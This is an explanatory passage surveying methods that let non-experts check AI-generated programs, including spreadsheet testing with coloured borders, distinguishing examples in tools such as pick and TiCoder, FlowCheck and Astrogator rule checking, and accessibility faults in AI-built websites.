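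Many of VLP's questions turned out to be unnecessary. With GPT-5.4, it asked about nine questions for each general programming task, and about a third led to no change in the code. For programs based on finance papers, it asked an average of 86 per task, of which about 39 led to no change. A non-expert who answered some of those 39 wrongly could introduce new faults.

Fewer questions would save effort but could leave more faults unmentioned. When Yuan and colleagues removed the links between request and description, the pass rate on a set of difficult tasks fell from 91.9% to 72.3% with GPT-5.4 and from 66.2% to 58.8% with DeepSeek. Much of VLP's benefit therefore seems to come from directing attention to the right lines. The simulated user could respond only to the lines covered by VLP's questions. Real users can read the others, but VLP is designed so that they don't have to, which means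 they rely on a language model to choose which lines they check.

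## Asking users to judge example cases

A shop owner may not know whether a discount formula is right, but she can usually say what a particular customer should pay. Some tools therefore show the user a specific case, ask whether the result is right, and use the answers to measure how thoroughly she has tested a program or to choose between several programs. The hard part is finding cases that would reveal a fault.

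### Ticks and coloured borders

In the late 1990s, Gregg Rothermel, Margaret Burnett and colleagues developed What You See Is What You Test (WYSIWYT), a method that helps spreadsheet users test their own formulas. *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) describes how it works in Forms/3, the research language from the 1997 debugging experiment. Every formula cell starts with a red border. If the user thinks a cell's value is right for the current inputs, she clicks a box in its corner. A tick appears, and the borders of that cell and the formula cells it depends on turn bluer. Changing a formula turns the affected borders back towards red.

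The border colours show how many of the references between cells the user has tested. In one example, a spreadsheet checks whether an office's order of pens and paper clips fits its budget. The user ticks the cell that gives the answer, but its formula contains an "if", and the current inputs have used only one of the two branches. The border stays only partly blue until she finds inputs that use the other branch. Fisher and colleagues track references because a large share of spreadsheet faults are references to the wrong cell.

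A formula can be wrong even when its border is fully blue. For example, the discount formula checks whether the price of one item is over £100, when it should check the order total. The owner enters one item at £120, sees £108 due and ticks it. She then enters two items at £20, sees £40 and ticks that. Both results are correct, and the two cases together use both branches and every reference, so the border turns fully blue. The fault appears only in a case such as three items at £40, and the colours don't prompt her to try one.

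Karen Rothermel led an experiment on the method in autumn 1999, according to *End-User Software Engineering*, an Oregon State University summary of the group's studies. People who used the method tested spreadsheets significantly more effectively and efficiently, even though they had no training in the theory behind the colours. They were also significantly less overconfident, which the researchers thought might partly explain the better testing. In the 1997 experiment, by contrast, live values made most students feel surer of their work, but they didn't correct more faults. A red border may help because it reminds people how much they haven't checked.

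Fisher and colleagues say earlier studies showed that the method helped people test "more adequately" and detect faults. They define adequate testing as covering all the references, and the colours show people which references they have yet to cover. People who see the colours should therefore do better on that measure even if they don't find more faults.

Thinking up suitable inputs is hard work, especially for people with no background in testing, so the group added a feature called Help Me Test, which looks for inputs that would use an untested reference. To reach the discount branch from a price of £40, for example, such a search can measure how far the price falls short of £100 and keep trying values that narrow the gap. Fisher and colleagues found that this kind of directed search was typically much more effective than picking inputs at random. In a study described by Oregon State University,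 12 people maintained a spreadsheet, and the six with Help Me Test did much better. Those six tried their own values first and used the feature when they got stuck. Burnett, Sheretov and colleagues adapted the method in *Testing Homogeneous Spreadsheet Grids* to large grids of similar formulas, where testing individual cells did not scale well.

### Cases on which two programs disagree

Another way to choose cases is to compare several versions of the program. Suppose the maths teacher asks for two versions of her coin app. A computer can quickly run both on all 3,072 combinations of arrangement and button, and show her only those where the two versions differ. If one version is correct and the other goes wrong in a single case, she only has to judge that case. She would probably have needed thousands of random button presses to find it herself.

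A case like this, where candidate programs give different results, is called a *distinguishing example*. The teacher doesn't need to know in advance which cases are risky, because the disagreement reveals them. Her answer is also useful whichever version is wrong, because it counts against one of them.

In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a tool called pick. Its public version works on regular expressions, patterns that describe what a piece of text may look like. Websites use them to check that a date or an email address has the right form. Even programmers find them hard to read. When Prasad and colleagues asked GPT-5 for one that accepted only valid dates, it produced five lines of brackets and digits.

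The tool works as follows:

1. A language model turns the user's description into several candidate patterns, usually about four. If two candidates accept exactly the same text, pick treats them as one.
2. The tool computes two pieces of text that help to separate the remaining candidates, and shows them to the user.
3. The user accepts or rejects each one, or marks it "unsure", which has no effect on the votes.
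4. If she accepts a piece of text, every candidate that matches it gets an upvote and every other candidate gets a downvote. If she rejects it, every candidate that matches it gets a downvote, and the others get nothing.
5. A candidate with two downvotes is out. The process repeats until no candidates remain, or only one remains and it has at least one upvote.

Rejecting a piece of text earns nobody an upvote because a candidate could otherwise win just by surviving while the user rejected everything else.

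To find a distinguishing example for patterns A and B, pick treats each pattern as the set of all texts it matches, written L(A) and L(B). It then picks a text from

L(A) ∩ ¬L(B) or L(B) ∩ ¬L(A),

which are the texts that A matches and B doesn't, and the reverse. Such sets can be infinite, but for regular expressions a computer can always work out whether they are empty and produce a member if they aren't.

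### Choosing a pattern for file paths

In an example from Prasad and colleagues, someone wants a pattern for Unix file paths, the addresses of files on systems such as Linux. The model supplies four candidates, R1 to R4. The table shows the vote each candidate received from each decision, and "out" marks a candidate's second downvote.

| Round | Text shown | User's decision | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
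| 1 | /a/a | Accept | up | down | down | up |
| 1 | ../a/ | Accept | down | up | down (out) | up |
| 2 | /a | Accept | up | down (out) | down | up |
| 2 | // | Reject | down (out) | none | none | none |
| Total | | | 2 up, 2 down | 1 up, 2 down | 0 up, 3 down | 3 up, 0 down |

After four judgments, only R4 is left. The tool keeps counting votes for eliminated candidates because the user may change an earlier answer, which can bring a candidate back.

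The last decision, to reject "//", is less obvious than it looks, because Linux accepts "//" as a path and treats it as the top-level folder. A user who knew this might have accepted it. R1 and R4 would then each have had three upvotes and one downvote, and pick would have shown her more paths. The tool shows "//" to the user without judging whether it is valid, and the result depends on her answer.

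Prasad and colleagues originally eliminated a candidate after one downvote, but large shares of people in their pilot studies then eliminated every candidate. The voting rule explains why. Whenever the user misjudges a case, the correct candidate gets a downvote, because it disagrees with her by definition. If she makes n judgments and gets each one wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that the correct candidate survives is

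- one downvote allowed to eliminate: (1 − e)ⁿ
- two downvotes needed to eliminate: (1 − e)ⁿ + n × e × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹.

If a user makes eight judgments, each with an independent 10% chance of error, she has a 43% chance of making no errors and an 81% chance of making at most one. A rule that tolerates one error therefore helps a lot, but with 16 judgments the chance of making at most one falls to 51%. A user who misunderstands what she wants, or what the cases mean, will also make the same mistake repeatedly, and tolerating more errors won't help much with that.

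If no candidate remains, the user can reword her description and ask for new ones. pick applies her earlier answers to the new candidates, so she doesn't have to start again.

### What people chose with pick

Prasad and colleagues tested pick on regular expressions and on access-control policies, which set out who may do what in a computer system. For each, they recruited three groups of 50 people through the participant-recruitment service Prolific. The control group chose from the list of candidates without judging examples, and could also answer that no candidate was correct or that they were unsure. The other two groups judged examples with pick, one with the candidates visible and one without.

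| Problem | Chose from a list | pick, candidates visible | pick, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy for accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy for a gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Policy for servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

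The figures are the share of people who ended up with the correct candidate or, for dates, with none. Both pick groups did better than the control group on every problem. Eight of these 14 differences were significant at the .05 level, but if the threshold is corrected for 14 comparisons (to about .0036), only the four for words and dates remain significant. The evidence is therefore stronger for regular expressions than for policies.

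The word problem shows how examples help. The task was to match words of at least two letters, made only of a and b, with a b in every even position. In the control group, 19 people chose a pattern that matches only words with an even number of letters. The pattern looks right, but testing it on "aba" reveals the error, because "aba" meets the description and doesn't match. Even among the 13 people in the control group who regularly used regular expressions, none got both the word problem and the date problem right.

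For dates, all four candidates were faulty. The most popular choice in the control group, again with 19 votes, mixed up the lengths of the months, so it accepted 31 April and rejected 31 January. About two thirds of the people who used pick eliminated all four candidates, while a quarter of the control group said none was correct.

That hit rate is high but hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. Someone who clicked "accept" or "reject" at random would usually eliminate every candidate, because each click has an even chance of adding a downvote to any given candidate. On the date problem, that would count as correct. In the policy study, a correct candidate was always available, so eliminating all the policies was a false alarm, and people using pick were two to four times as likely as the control group to do it. Prasad and colleagues see some advantage in this, since a person with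 no policy knows that something has gone wrong, while someone who picks a slightly wrong policy may not find out for a long time. The tendency to eliminate everything probably explains some of the success on dates, but it can't explain all of it, because people using pick also chose the correct candidate more often when there was one.

The studies required four upvotes before pick settled on a candidate, while the public version requires one by default. This gave participants more cases to judge and more chances to make mistakes. The control group's task was also harder than it might be in practice, because they worked from a static list of candidates. A comparison with people who could type in their own examples would show how much of the benefit comes from pick's choice of cases.

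Hiding the candidates made no significant difference, which is promising for non-programmers, who would get nothing from seeing them. But 44 of the 50 people in each pick group said that seeing the candidates was, or would be, useful. All the participants had some programming experience, so the study doesn't show that non-programmers would do as well.

### Coloured lights

The third study came closer to testing non-experts. It used linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, which engineers use to specify how robots and other systems should behave. Fifty people who were not assumed to know the notation looked at sequences of red, green and blue lights and decided whether each sequence fitted a description, such as "Red is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first". They never saw the candidate formulas, which people trained in the notation had written,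 sometimes incorrectly, in two earlier studies.

Across three problems, the pick users reached the correct formula in 84 of 150 attempts (56%). In two earlier studies, the trained people were right 43% and 44% of the time. Most of the advantage came from the "exactly one state" problem, and the differences on the other two problems were not significant.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that novices using pick can match people with training, but the two groups did different tasks. The trained participants had to write a formula, while the pick users only had to find the correct one among three, seven or nine candidates that always included it. A fairer conclusion is that people who can't read a formula can still help to select one. Doing so took a fair amount of patience, since those who reached the correct formula made a median of 8, 16 or 14 judgments, depending on the problem.

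### TiCoder and ordinary code

Regular expressions and policies are small, specialized languages. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, apply a similar idea to Python. Their tool, TiCoder, asks a language model for a batch of programs and a batch of tests, runs every test on every program, and shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly. It scores each test as

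smaller group ÷ larger group,

where one group of programs passes the test and the other fails it. If 50 programs pass and 50 fail, the score is 1, and TiCoder can discard half of them whichever way the user answers. If 90 pass and 10 fail, the score is 0.11. A test that every program passes scores 0, because the answer wouldn't help to choose between them.

In the user study, 15 programmers each did three tasks, using a different version of the tool for each. Every task had five programs, four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5 and a correct one from the problem collection that supplied the task. One version listed all five. In the other two, the participant first answered two test questions, and the tool removed the programs inconsistent with the answers. Participants then had to find the correct program among those left.

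| | List only | Judge an answer | Supply an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correctness (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Correctness improved significantly only for people who judged a displayed answer (p = .001). Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental load, but neither significantly changed the time taken. The researchers had chosen the tests so that correct answers always removed one or two faulty programs, whereas on real tasks the model's tests might remove none.

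One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. When TiCoder displayed 0 for people to accept or reject, everyone accepted it. When people had to supply the answer themselves, half of them said 3, presumably because they noticed the gap between 2 and 4 and forgot that the count started at 0.

People may be inclined to agree with whatever answer a tool displays, so it may not always be best to display one and ask them to judge it. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that some people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had displayed it. In another task, both displayed answers were wrong and everyone rejected them, but those answers may have been easier to judge. One treated "Hello_world" as consisting only of lowercase letters and an underscore, despite the capital H.

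A wrong answer does more harm in TiCoder than in pick, because TiCoder discards a program after a single disagreement. Anyone who answered 3 lost the only correct program and could then at best say that none of the rest was right. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let people skip a question. A non-programmer would also struggle with the last step, because choosing between the remaining programs meant reading their code or testing them further.

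### Faults that all the candidates share

Distinguishing examples can reveal a fault only if at least one candidate doesn't have it. In the date problem, three of the four faulty patterns reject 29 February 2024, a valid date. The fourth accepts it because it accepts any eight digits with slashes in the right places. If the model had produced only the first three patterns, comparing them would not have produced this date as an example.

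Omissions are especially likely to go unnoticed. If an AI system writes four booking forms and none of them blocks past dates, all four will accept last Tuesday, so the user won't be asked about it. As with descriptions and diagrams, she would have to think of the case herself, and she could then add it to pick as her own example.

In Fakhoury and colleagues' tests, every candidate program was wrong for 13% of 427 short Python problems, even though GPT-4-32k, a model from 2023, wrote 100 programs for each problem. No series of questions could have led to a correct program in those cases. Across all 427 problems, TiCoder's top choice was correct 67% of the time before any questions, 82% after one pass-or-fail question and 84% after five. These gains assume a user who always answers correctly, because the researchers took the answers from a correct program.

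Using several different AI models could make the candidates more varied. Prasad and colleagues also suggest adding candidates based on common human misunderstandings. More varied candidates would reveal more faults, but the user might have more cases to judge.

### Cases that are hard to judge

A case is easy to judge only if it is small and the user knows the answer. Access-control policies are ideal because each case is a single request, such as a teaching assistant asking to grade a submitted assignment, no matter how long the policy becomes.

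Database queries are much harder to check this way. Prasad and colleagues decided not to apply pick to SQL because a query's result makes sense only alongside the data it came from. An earlier system, APEL, did use distinguishing examples for SQL, with small databases to keep the results manageable, but people still had trouble judging the results, particularly when they involved totals or other calculations. For example, a shop owner choosing between two figures for average spending per customer can't tell which is right unless the tool can reproduce the disagreement with three or four sales that she can add up herself.

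A case that separates the candidates well can still be unhelpful to a person. Prasad and colleagues give the example of 10-10-2012, which might separate two date patterns but leaves the user unsure which number is the day. In 22-04-2012, the day is clearly 22. So pick also asks the language model to suggest meaningful examples, even if they separate the candidates less well.

### Why most code is harder to compare

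pick is guaranteed to be able to find a disagreement between candidates only if a computer can take the opposite of a candidate, combine two candidates, and decide whether two candidates mean the same thing. Regular expressions allow all of this, and so do policies if the tool limits the number of people and resources it considers. Ordinary programming languages don't, because no general method can decide whether two Python programs always behave identically.

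Fakhoury and colleagues call it "inconceivable" to compute distinguishing inputs for a language like Python, which may be too strong. Bounded model checking, the technique in VLP, can look for such inputs up to a set limit, but can't rule out a difference beyond it. TiCoder instead relies on the language model to suggest tests that happen to expose a difference. These tests could easily miss a rare difference, and the user has no way to know what the tests missed.

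Two versions of the coin app are unusually easy to compare because a computer can try every case. A shop's website keeps records of customers, stock and past orders, so one case might involve two people trying to buy the last item at the same moment. If a tool found that two versions of the website handled this differently, it would still have to present the whole sequence of events clearly enough for the owner to say which version was right.

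## Checking code against behaviour the user points out

When a user judges an example case, her answer covers only that case. She could instead state a rule that applies to every case, such as "nobody works more than eight hours a day", and have a tool check the code against it. She decides what should happen, and the tool does the exhaustive checking that she could not do by hand. If the tool follows a fixed procedure, it also gives the same answer every time it checks the same code, which a language model may not.

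VLP's model checking divides the work similarly, but the user approves rules that the system proposes. The tools below let her state rules herself, or at least read them, in terms of familiar things such as cells, buttons or files.

### Ranges in a payroll spreadsheet

The Oregon State group that invented the coloured borders also let people attach *assertions* to spreadsheet cells. An assertion is a statement about what must be true of a program, and in these spreadsheets it was usually a range. Wilson, Burnett and colleagues, in *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming* (2003), use the example of a payroll spreadsheet. The user enters "0 to 8" for the hours worked on each weekday and "0 to 40" for the weekly total. The system then works out for itself which totals the formula could produce. The formula mistakenly counts Tuesday twice, so it adds up six ranges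 instead of five:

6 × (0 to 8) = 0 to 48.

This doesn't match the user's 0 to 40, so the system circles the two ranges in red.

Suppose an employee worked six hours every day. The faulty formula gives 36 hours instead of 30, a believable total within the limit of 40. A check on that value alone would find nothing wrong, but the red circle would still appear because it is based on every total the formula could produce. Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues (2004), in *Software Engineering for End-User Programmers*, contrast this with Excel's data validation feature, which checked what people typed into a cell but did not use the ranges to work out what formulas could produce.

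A range is still a coarse description of a calculation. If the formula counted Tuesday twice and left out Wednesday, it would add up five ranges and get exactly 0 to 40, so the system would find no conflict.

Burnett, Cook and Pendse tested assertions in a controlled experiment with 59 spreadsheet users, published in 2003. All participants had the coloured borders, and one group also had assertions. Cook and colleagues report that the group with assertions found significantly more faults and found them faster. Few techniques for non-experts have a controlled result this favourable. Cook and colleagues add that nearly all of the research group's studies used business students.

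However, the participants did not have to think of the rules themselves. The assertions were correct and, according to Oregon State University's summary, "pre-planted by us computer scientists". A student researcher's report published by the Computing Research Association says that a 35-minute tutorial had taught participants what a conflict was and how it could lead them to an error. The experiment therefore shows that people can make good use of rules written by experts.

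Wilson and colleagues ran a follow-up to find out whether people would write their own assertions. They gave 16 business students the same two faulty spreadsheets and never mentioned assertions. The Help Me Test feature displayed guesses that were usually wrong by design, such as "−1 to 0" for Monday's hours, and a pop-up explained how to correct them. Fifteen of the 16 students entered assertions, creating 279 in total, and 95% were identical to the ones the researchers had devised. In the first task, students created 74% of their assertions by editing a guess. In the second, they created 33% that way and wrote most of their assertions from scratch.

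Students fixed the fault after 18 of the 39 red circles around a value and 30 of the 54 around conflicting ranges. Wilson and colleagues reported no comparison with people who lacked assertions, so the students might have found some of these faults anyway. Students' ratings of their spreadsheets correlated fairly well with actual correctness (0.66 and 0.52), but this only means that those with better spreadsheets tended to give higher ratings. All of them could still have been overconfident.

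### A discount that never reaches the basket

Web apps can go wrong in ways that no range would reveal. In an example from Vir and Zhang, a shopper types the promo code SAVE20, which should take 20% off, and clicks "Apply". Suppose the basket holds £100 of goods. The app calculates the new total of £80 and displays "Discount applied!", but it never saves or shows that total, so the basket still comes to £100.

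FlowCheck, Vir and Zhang's tool, lets the app's owner state the missing behaviour by clicking on the app itself:

1. She opens the app in FlowCheck, which lays a template over it: "When I take [action], these update: [component]".
2. She clicks the "Apply" button to fill in the action.
3. She clicks the total to fill in the component. She can add further effects, and can pick saved data from a list because it isn't visible on the page.
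4. FlowCheck draws a dashed line from the action to each effect, so that she can review the rule.

With the promo code as the source of the new total, FlowCheck records the rule as

P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1.

Here A is an action, w means writing a value to something, and r means reading a value from something. P looks like a probability, though for now FlowCheck accepts only 1 ("always") and 0 ("never"). The rule means that whenever someone clicks "Apply", the app must write a new total that comes from the promo code.

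FlowCheck then examines the code without running it (*static analysis*). It uses CodeQL, an existing engine that turns source code into a searchable database of the paths a program can take and where each value comes from. FlowCheck finds the code that the "Apply" button triggers and makes three queries about it.

| Query | Broken app | App after an obvious repair |
|---|---|---|
| Does at least one route write a new total? | No | Yes |
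| Does every route write a new total? | No | No, because an invalid code leaves the total alone |
| Does the new total come from the promo code and nothing else? | There is no new total to trace | Apparently not, because it comes from the old total |

The broken app fails the rule because it writes only the success message. Suppose the AI system repairs the app so that it saves and displays the £80 total whenever the code is valid. By FlowCheck's published definitions, the repaired app would still fail, as the last column shows. The rule requires a new total on every route, including the one for a mistyped code. It also requires the total to come from the promo code, but the code only decides whether the app discounts the old total. The owner's rule sounds right in English, but it would raise a false alarm about a correct program.

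She could attach a condition to the click, so that the rule applies only when the promo code is valid. FlowCheck would then confirm that the update sits inside an "if" that reads the promo box, but not that the "if" looks for the right code. It also doesn't do any arithmetic. If the app multiplied the total by 1.2 instead of 0.8, the basket would rise to £120, and the app would still pass a rule that the new total must come from the old one.

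### Twenty-three silent failures

To find out what such rules would need to cover, Vir and Zhang had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the app builder Lovable each make the same four apps. Each app went through four scripted stages: a first version, an added feature, a reorganization of the code and a change to an existing feature. The researchers wrote down beforehand what they expected, then checked the results by hand. They found 23 distinct failures and sorted them into five categories.

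| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| The display doesn't match what it claims to show | Clicking a thumbnail in a gallery opens a different picture |
| A later change drops an earlier rule | After a request to allow several speakers per slot, one speaker can occupy several slots |
| The interface offers something that doesn't work | Dropping a card on "Move a card here to set aside" does nothing |
| A change breaks a working feature | Task cards stop showing their status after a redesign |
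| The app doesn't save data properly | A gallery stores favourites by position, so reloading it marks the wrong pictures |

Eleven of the 23 failures were caused by a missing or incorrect link between an action and a visible effect, which FlowCheck's rules can fully express. Some of the others involved gestures such as dragging and swiping. Apps implement these in so many ways that static analysis can't detect them with a single pattern.

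Even with a perfect set of rules, then, FlowCheck could be sure of catching only 11 of these 23 failures (48%). If the owner stated rules for half of those 11, it would catch about 24%. Vir and Zhang also list 34 kinds of rule that users might want and count 29 as at least partly checkable. But they drew up that list themselves, partly from their own experience of building such apps, so the 11 of 23 is a better guide to what a user would gain. That figure is still rough because it comes from only four apps.

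Saved rules would probably be most useful against the second category. All three systems confused "several speakers per slot" with "several slots per speaker", and an owner who tested only the feature she had just requested would have had no reason to retest the old rule. A tool could recheck it after every change. FlowCheck doesn't yet do this, since it checks one version of an app at a time and leaves updating rules to future work.

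### Thirty planted faults

For the main test, Vir and Zhang used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build four apps modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. They wrote 14 to 21 rules for each app, then guided an agent to introduce subtle faults that broke about half of them. FlowCheck flagged all 30 faults and raised no false alarms. The researchers also asked three language models to find bugs in the same code. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, finding 26 with the most detailed of three prompts.

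This comparison heavily favours FlowCheck. Every planted fault broke a rule that the researchers had already written in FlowCheck's language, so the test excluded any fault that the language can't express. FlowCheck also had those rules to work from, while the models had at most a list of the app's features and a checklist of things to look for. FlowCheck's score of 30 out of 30 is good evidence that it checks rules correctly, but it doesn't measure how many naturally occurring faults an owner would catch.

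Some of the models' misses are debatable too. In the Amazon-style app, the code for marking a laptop as a favourite did nothing for one tier of customer. A model identified this fault but dismissed it, because the app set every customer's tier to "free" and the faulty code could never run. That was reasonable for the app as it stood, since the fault would matter only if the owner later added other tiers.

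No lay users took part in this work. The researchers wrote the rules for the main test, and they plan to study whether vibe coders can use the language and understand the results. For now, the claim that non-programmers can state useful rules by clicking on an app is based mainly on how similar the task is to things they can already do.

A language model could write the rules instead. Vir and Zhang tried this with the Amazon-style app, which contained seven planted faults. Writing rules first helped each model find more faults: Claude went from five to six, DeepSeek from three to five and Gemini from three to four. But in each run, more than half of Claude's rules were invalid, often because they used names that didn't exist in the app. The models also read the faulty code before writing their rules, so the rules could have the same flaw that Vir and Zhang criticize in automatic test generators,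 which derive the expected result from what the code already does. Owners would need to review the rules, which would be a lot of work because Claude produced 30 to 60 in each run.

FlowCheck also works poorly with React and Vue, popular toolkits that build the page while the app runs. The source then contains few of the buttons and totals the owner sees, so FlowCheck can't fully connect her clicks to the code. The researchers avoided the problem in both studies by using plain JavaScript.

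### Rules that read like a request

Astrogator, the system presented in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, has the user confirm a written rule instead of building one by clicking. It checks programs in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing remote computers by sending them instructions from a controlling computer.

The paper's researchers asked six language models for a program to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b". They meant a copy within the remote computer. All six models wrote code that sent a file from the controlling computer to the remote one, which is also a reasonable reading. Astrogator's *formal query language* makes the user's choice explicit. A request to move a file, for example, becomes

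move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt".

Astrogator's query language is close enough to English for a user to read, but each phrase has only one meaning. It also leaves out details she couldn't judge. For example, the query to install numpy, a Python package, is just "install numpy". On Debian, a version of Linux, the package is called python3-numpy, and Astrogator looks up that name in a trusted database. Many of the AI-written programs got such names wrong, and few non-experts would have noticed.

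Once the user has approved a query, Astrogator's verifier works out how the program would change the remote computer, such as which files it would create and who would own them. It then checks that these changes include the ones in the query. The analysis is symbolic, so the verifier doesn't have to run the program on a real machine.

In a test on 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. A user who rejects every program Astrogator can't verify would therefore reject 17% of the correct programs (the false alarm rate) and at least 92% of the incorrect ones (the hit rate). If 200 of 1,000 programs were faulty, the user would accept 664 correct programs and at most 16 faulty ones, so the faulty share would fall from 20% to at most about 2.4%.

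These figures are more informative than FlowCheck's 30 out of 30 because language models wrote the faulty programs while attempting the tasks. But the 83% and 92% measure only how well the verifier works when the query is right. The paper leaves turning the request into a query for later work, suggesting that a language model could do it and that the user would catch any mistakes. If the user approved a wrong query, a program could pass the check and still not do what the user wanted.

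### What a passed check leaves open

A rule applies to every case, but it constrains only the behaviour it mentions. If the effect of the top-row button in the maths teacher's coin app depends only on the current arrangement of the coins, she could specify the correct result for all 512 arrangements with two rules: the button turns over all three coins in the top row, and it never changes any other coin.

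If she states only the second rule, the top row could end up in any of eight states after a press, for each of the 512 starting arrangements. So 8⁵¹² different button behaviours would pass the check, and only one of them is right. FlowCheck wouldn't narrow this down much even if she stated both rules, because it can check that a press writes something to each coin but not that heads becomes tails.

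The Astrogator paper makes the general point using sets. U is the set of all programs the user would be happy with, and S is the set of all programs that satisfy her stated rules. If her rules are correct but incomplete, U lies inside S. Passing the check shows that a program is in S, but whether it is also in U depends on requirements she didn't state, which no tool can look up.

Making rules longer doesn't always help, because users may not know what to add. For example, a program that downloads a project with the tool git will fail if git isn't installed, but only someone who already knew that could mention it in a query. Astrogator is designed to compare the program with the query and report the extra choices the program made, such as installing git or assuming it was there, so that the user can object. This could expose an unwanted addition like the shop owner's UK-only reminder emails,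 which FlowCheck would miss unless she had a rule about it. The 21-task test left out this reporting step and accepted any program that satisfied its query.

A list of extra choices wouldn't necessarily reveal something missing from both the query and the program, such as a rule against past dates in a booking form. In the follow-up study of spreadsheet assertions, the students supplied the correct range for hours worked once the system had displayed a ridiculous one. Most people know that nobody works −1 hours on a Monday but wouldn't think to say so. A tool for web apps could likewise fill in the booking form with last Tuesday's date and show the owner the confirmation. That might prompt her to state the missing rule more reliably than a list of sensible suggestions from a language model, which she could approve without much thought.

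## Checking generated visual and physical designs

Users can check much of a web page, a chart or a 3D model of a bracket by looking at it, so these designs seem easier to check than the code behind a coin app. But each also has properties that don't appear in the view the user has open.

| Design | What she can judge by looking | What needs another kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Layout, style, a wrong picture, an obviously missing button | Other screen sizes, error messages, use with a keyboard or a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud) |
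| Chart | Overlapping labels, a missing legend, clashing colours | Whether the numbers are right, and what data it leaves out |
| Physical part | Overall shape, a missing hole | Strength, fit with other parts, whether anyone can manufacture it |

Even in the middle column, she has to know what should be there. A sign-up form with no privacy notice looks tidy, not faulty.

People's preferences are a poor guide to whether a generated web page works well. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) asked raters to compare pages generated by a Google system with pages that hired developers had made for the same requests. Raters preferred the developer's page in 50% of comparisons and the generated page in about 35%, and had no preference in the rest. Generated pages can evidently look nearly as good as professional ones, but a rater who likes a page hasn't necessarily tried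 it on a phone or without a mouse.

### Grey text on white

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, define the contrast between two colours as

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05),

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Black text on white has a contrast of 1.05 / 0.05, or 21 to 1. Text of normal size needs at least 4.5 to 1.

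For example, the mid-grey #999999 has red, green and blue values of 153 out of 255, or 0.6 of the maximum. Screen brightness isn't proportional to these values, so the grey's luminance is ((0.6 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 ≈ 0.319, and its contrast with white is 1.05 / 0.369 ≈ 2.85. That is well below the limit, but many people with good eyesight would read this grey text on white comfortably and see nothing wrong.

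| Text colour | Contrast on white | Contrast on pale grey (#F5F5F5) |
|---|---|---|
| #999999 | 2.85 | 2.61 |
| #777777 | 4.48 | 4.11 |
| #767676 | 4.54 | 4.17 |

The last two greys look identical, but on a white background one fails the contrast limit and the other passes. On a pale grey panel, both fail. The limit is a convention, and text just below it doesn't suddenly become unreadable. But a few lines of code can find this fault far more reliably than someone glancing at the design.

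### Ninety websites

In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents build 90 websites with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The sites were split equally among course catalogues, meal planners and travel journals with charts. Scripts then used each site as a visitor would, for example by creating a recipe and adding it to a weekly plan, while three automated checkers examined the pages.

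Eighty of the 90 sites passed every test of whether their features worked, but all 90 had accessibility faults. The average site had about 80 faulty elements, and about 63 elements with too little contrast. Low contrast often recurred across a site's captions, tables and buttons, probably because the site reused one poor choice of colour.

| Fault | Sites affected (of 90) | Possible effect on a visitor |
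|---|---|---|
| Too little contrast | 90 | Someone with poor eyesight can't read the text |
| A control lacks a proper name or role in the code | 58 | A screen reader says "button" but not what it does |
| A control's hidden name omits its visible words | 36 | Someone using voice control reads out the label and nothing happens |
| Part of the page doesn't work with a keyboard | 22 | Someone who can't use a mouse gets stuck |
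| An image or chart has no text alternative | 21 | A blind visitor doesn't learn what it contains |

Only the first of these has a visible sign. In one catalogue, a button read "EpochHistory, in context" on the screen, but its hidden name was "Go to course catalog". Clicking the button would not reveal the mismatch to a sighted owner.

Huq and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning in 81 runs. It mentioned accessibility in 39 of them, but no agent ran an accessibility check. Setting the models to reason for longer made no significant difference.

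Three blind testers also tried one site of each kind, and they reported fewer problems on the site where the checkers flagged more. The checkers flagged 15 elements on the meal planner, where the testers reported ten, seven and five problems. They flagged 25 on the travel journal, where the testers reported two, two and three. This is partly expected, since low contrast doesn't affect someone who is listening to the page. Checkers also miss faults of meaning, as *AccessGuru* (2025) points out. A checker can confirm that a photo has a description but may not detect that the description is wrong. An owner can therefore take a flagged fault seriously without treating a clean report as proof that everyone can use her site.

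People also write code with these faults. In earlier studies summarized by Huq and colleagues, language models wrote slightly more accessible code than people did, so hiring a developer would not necessarily have avoided the faults. However, *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of the field, reports that audits are difficult to compare because researchers have few shared benchmarks.

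### Bringing hidden faults into view

An *overlay* draws the results of a check on top of the page. It might outline all low-contrast text in red, or number the controls in the order the Tab key reaches them. The owner no longer has to estimate contrast by eye, and she can see when the keyboard order is odd. Contrast overlays use sound measurements, but none of these audits tested whether seeing one helps owners catch more faults.

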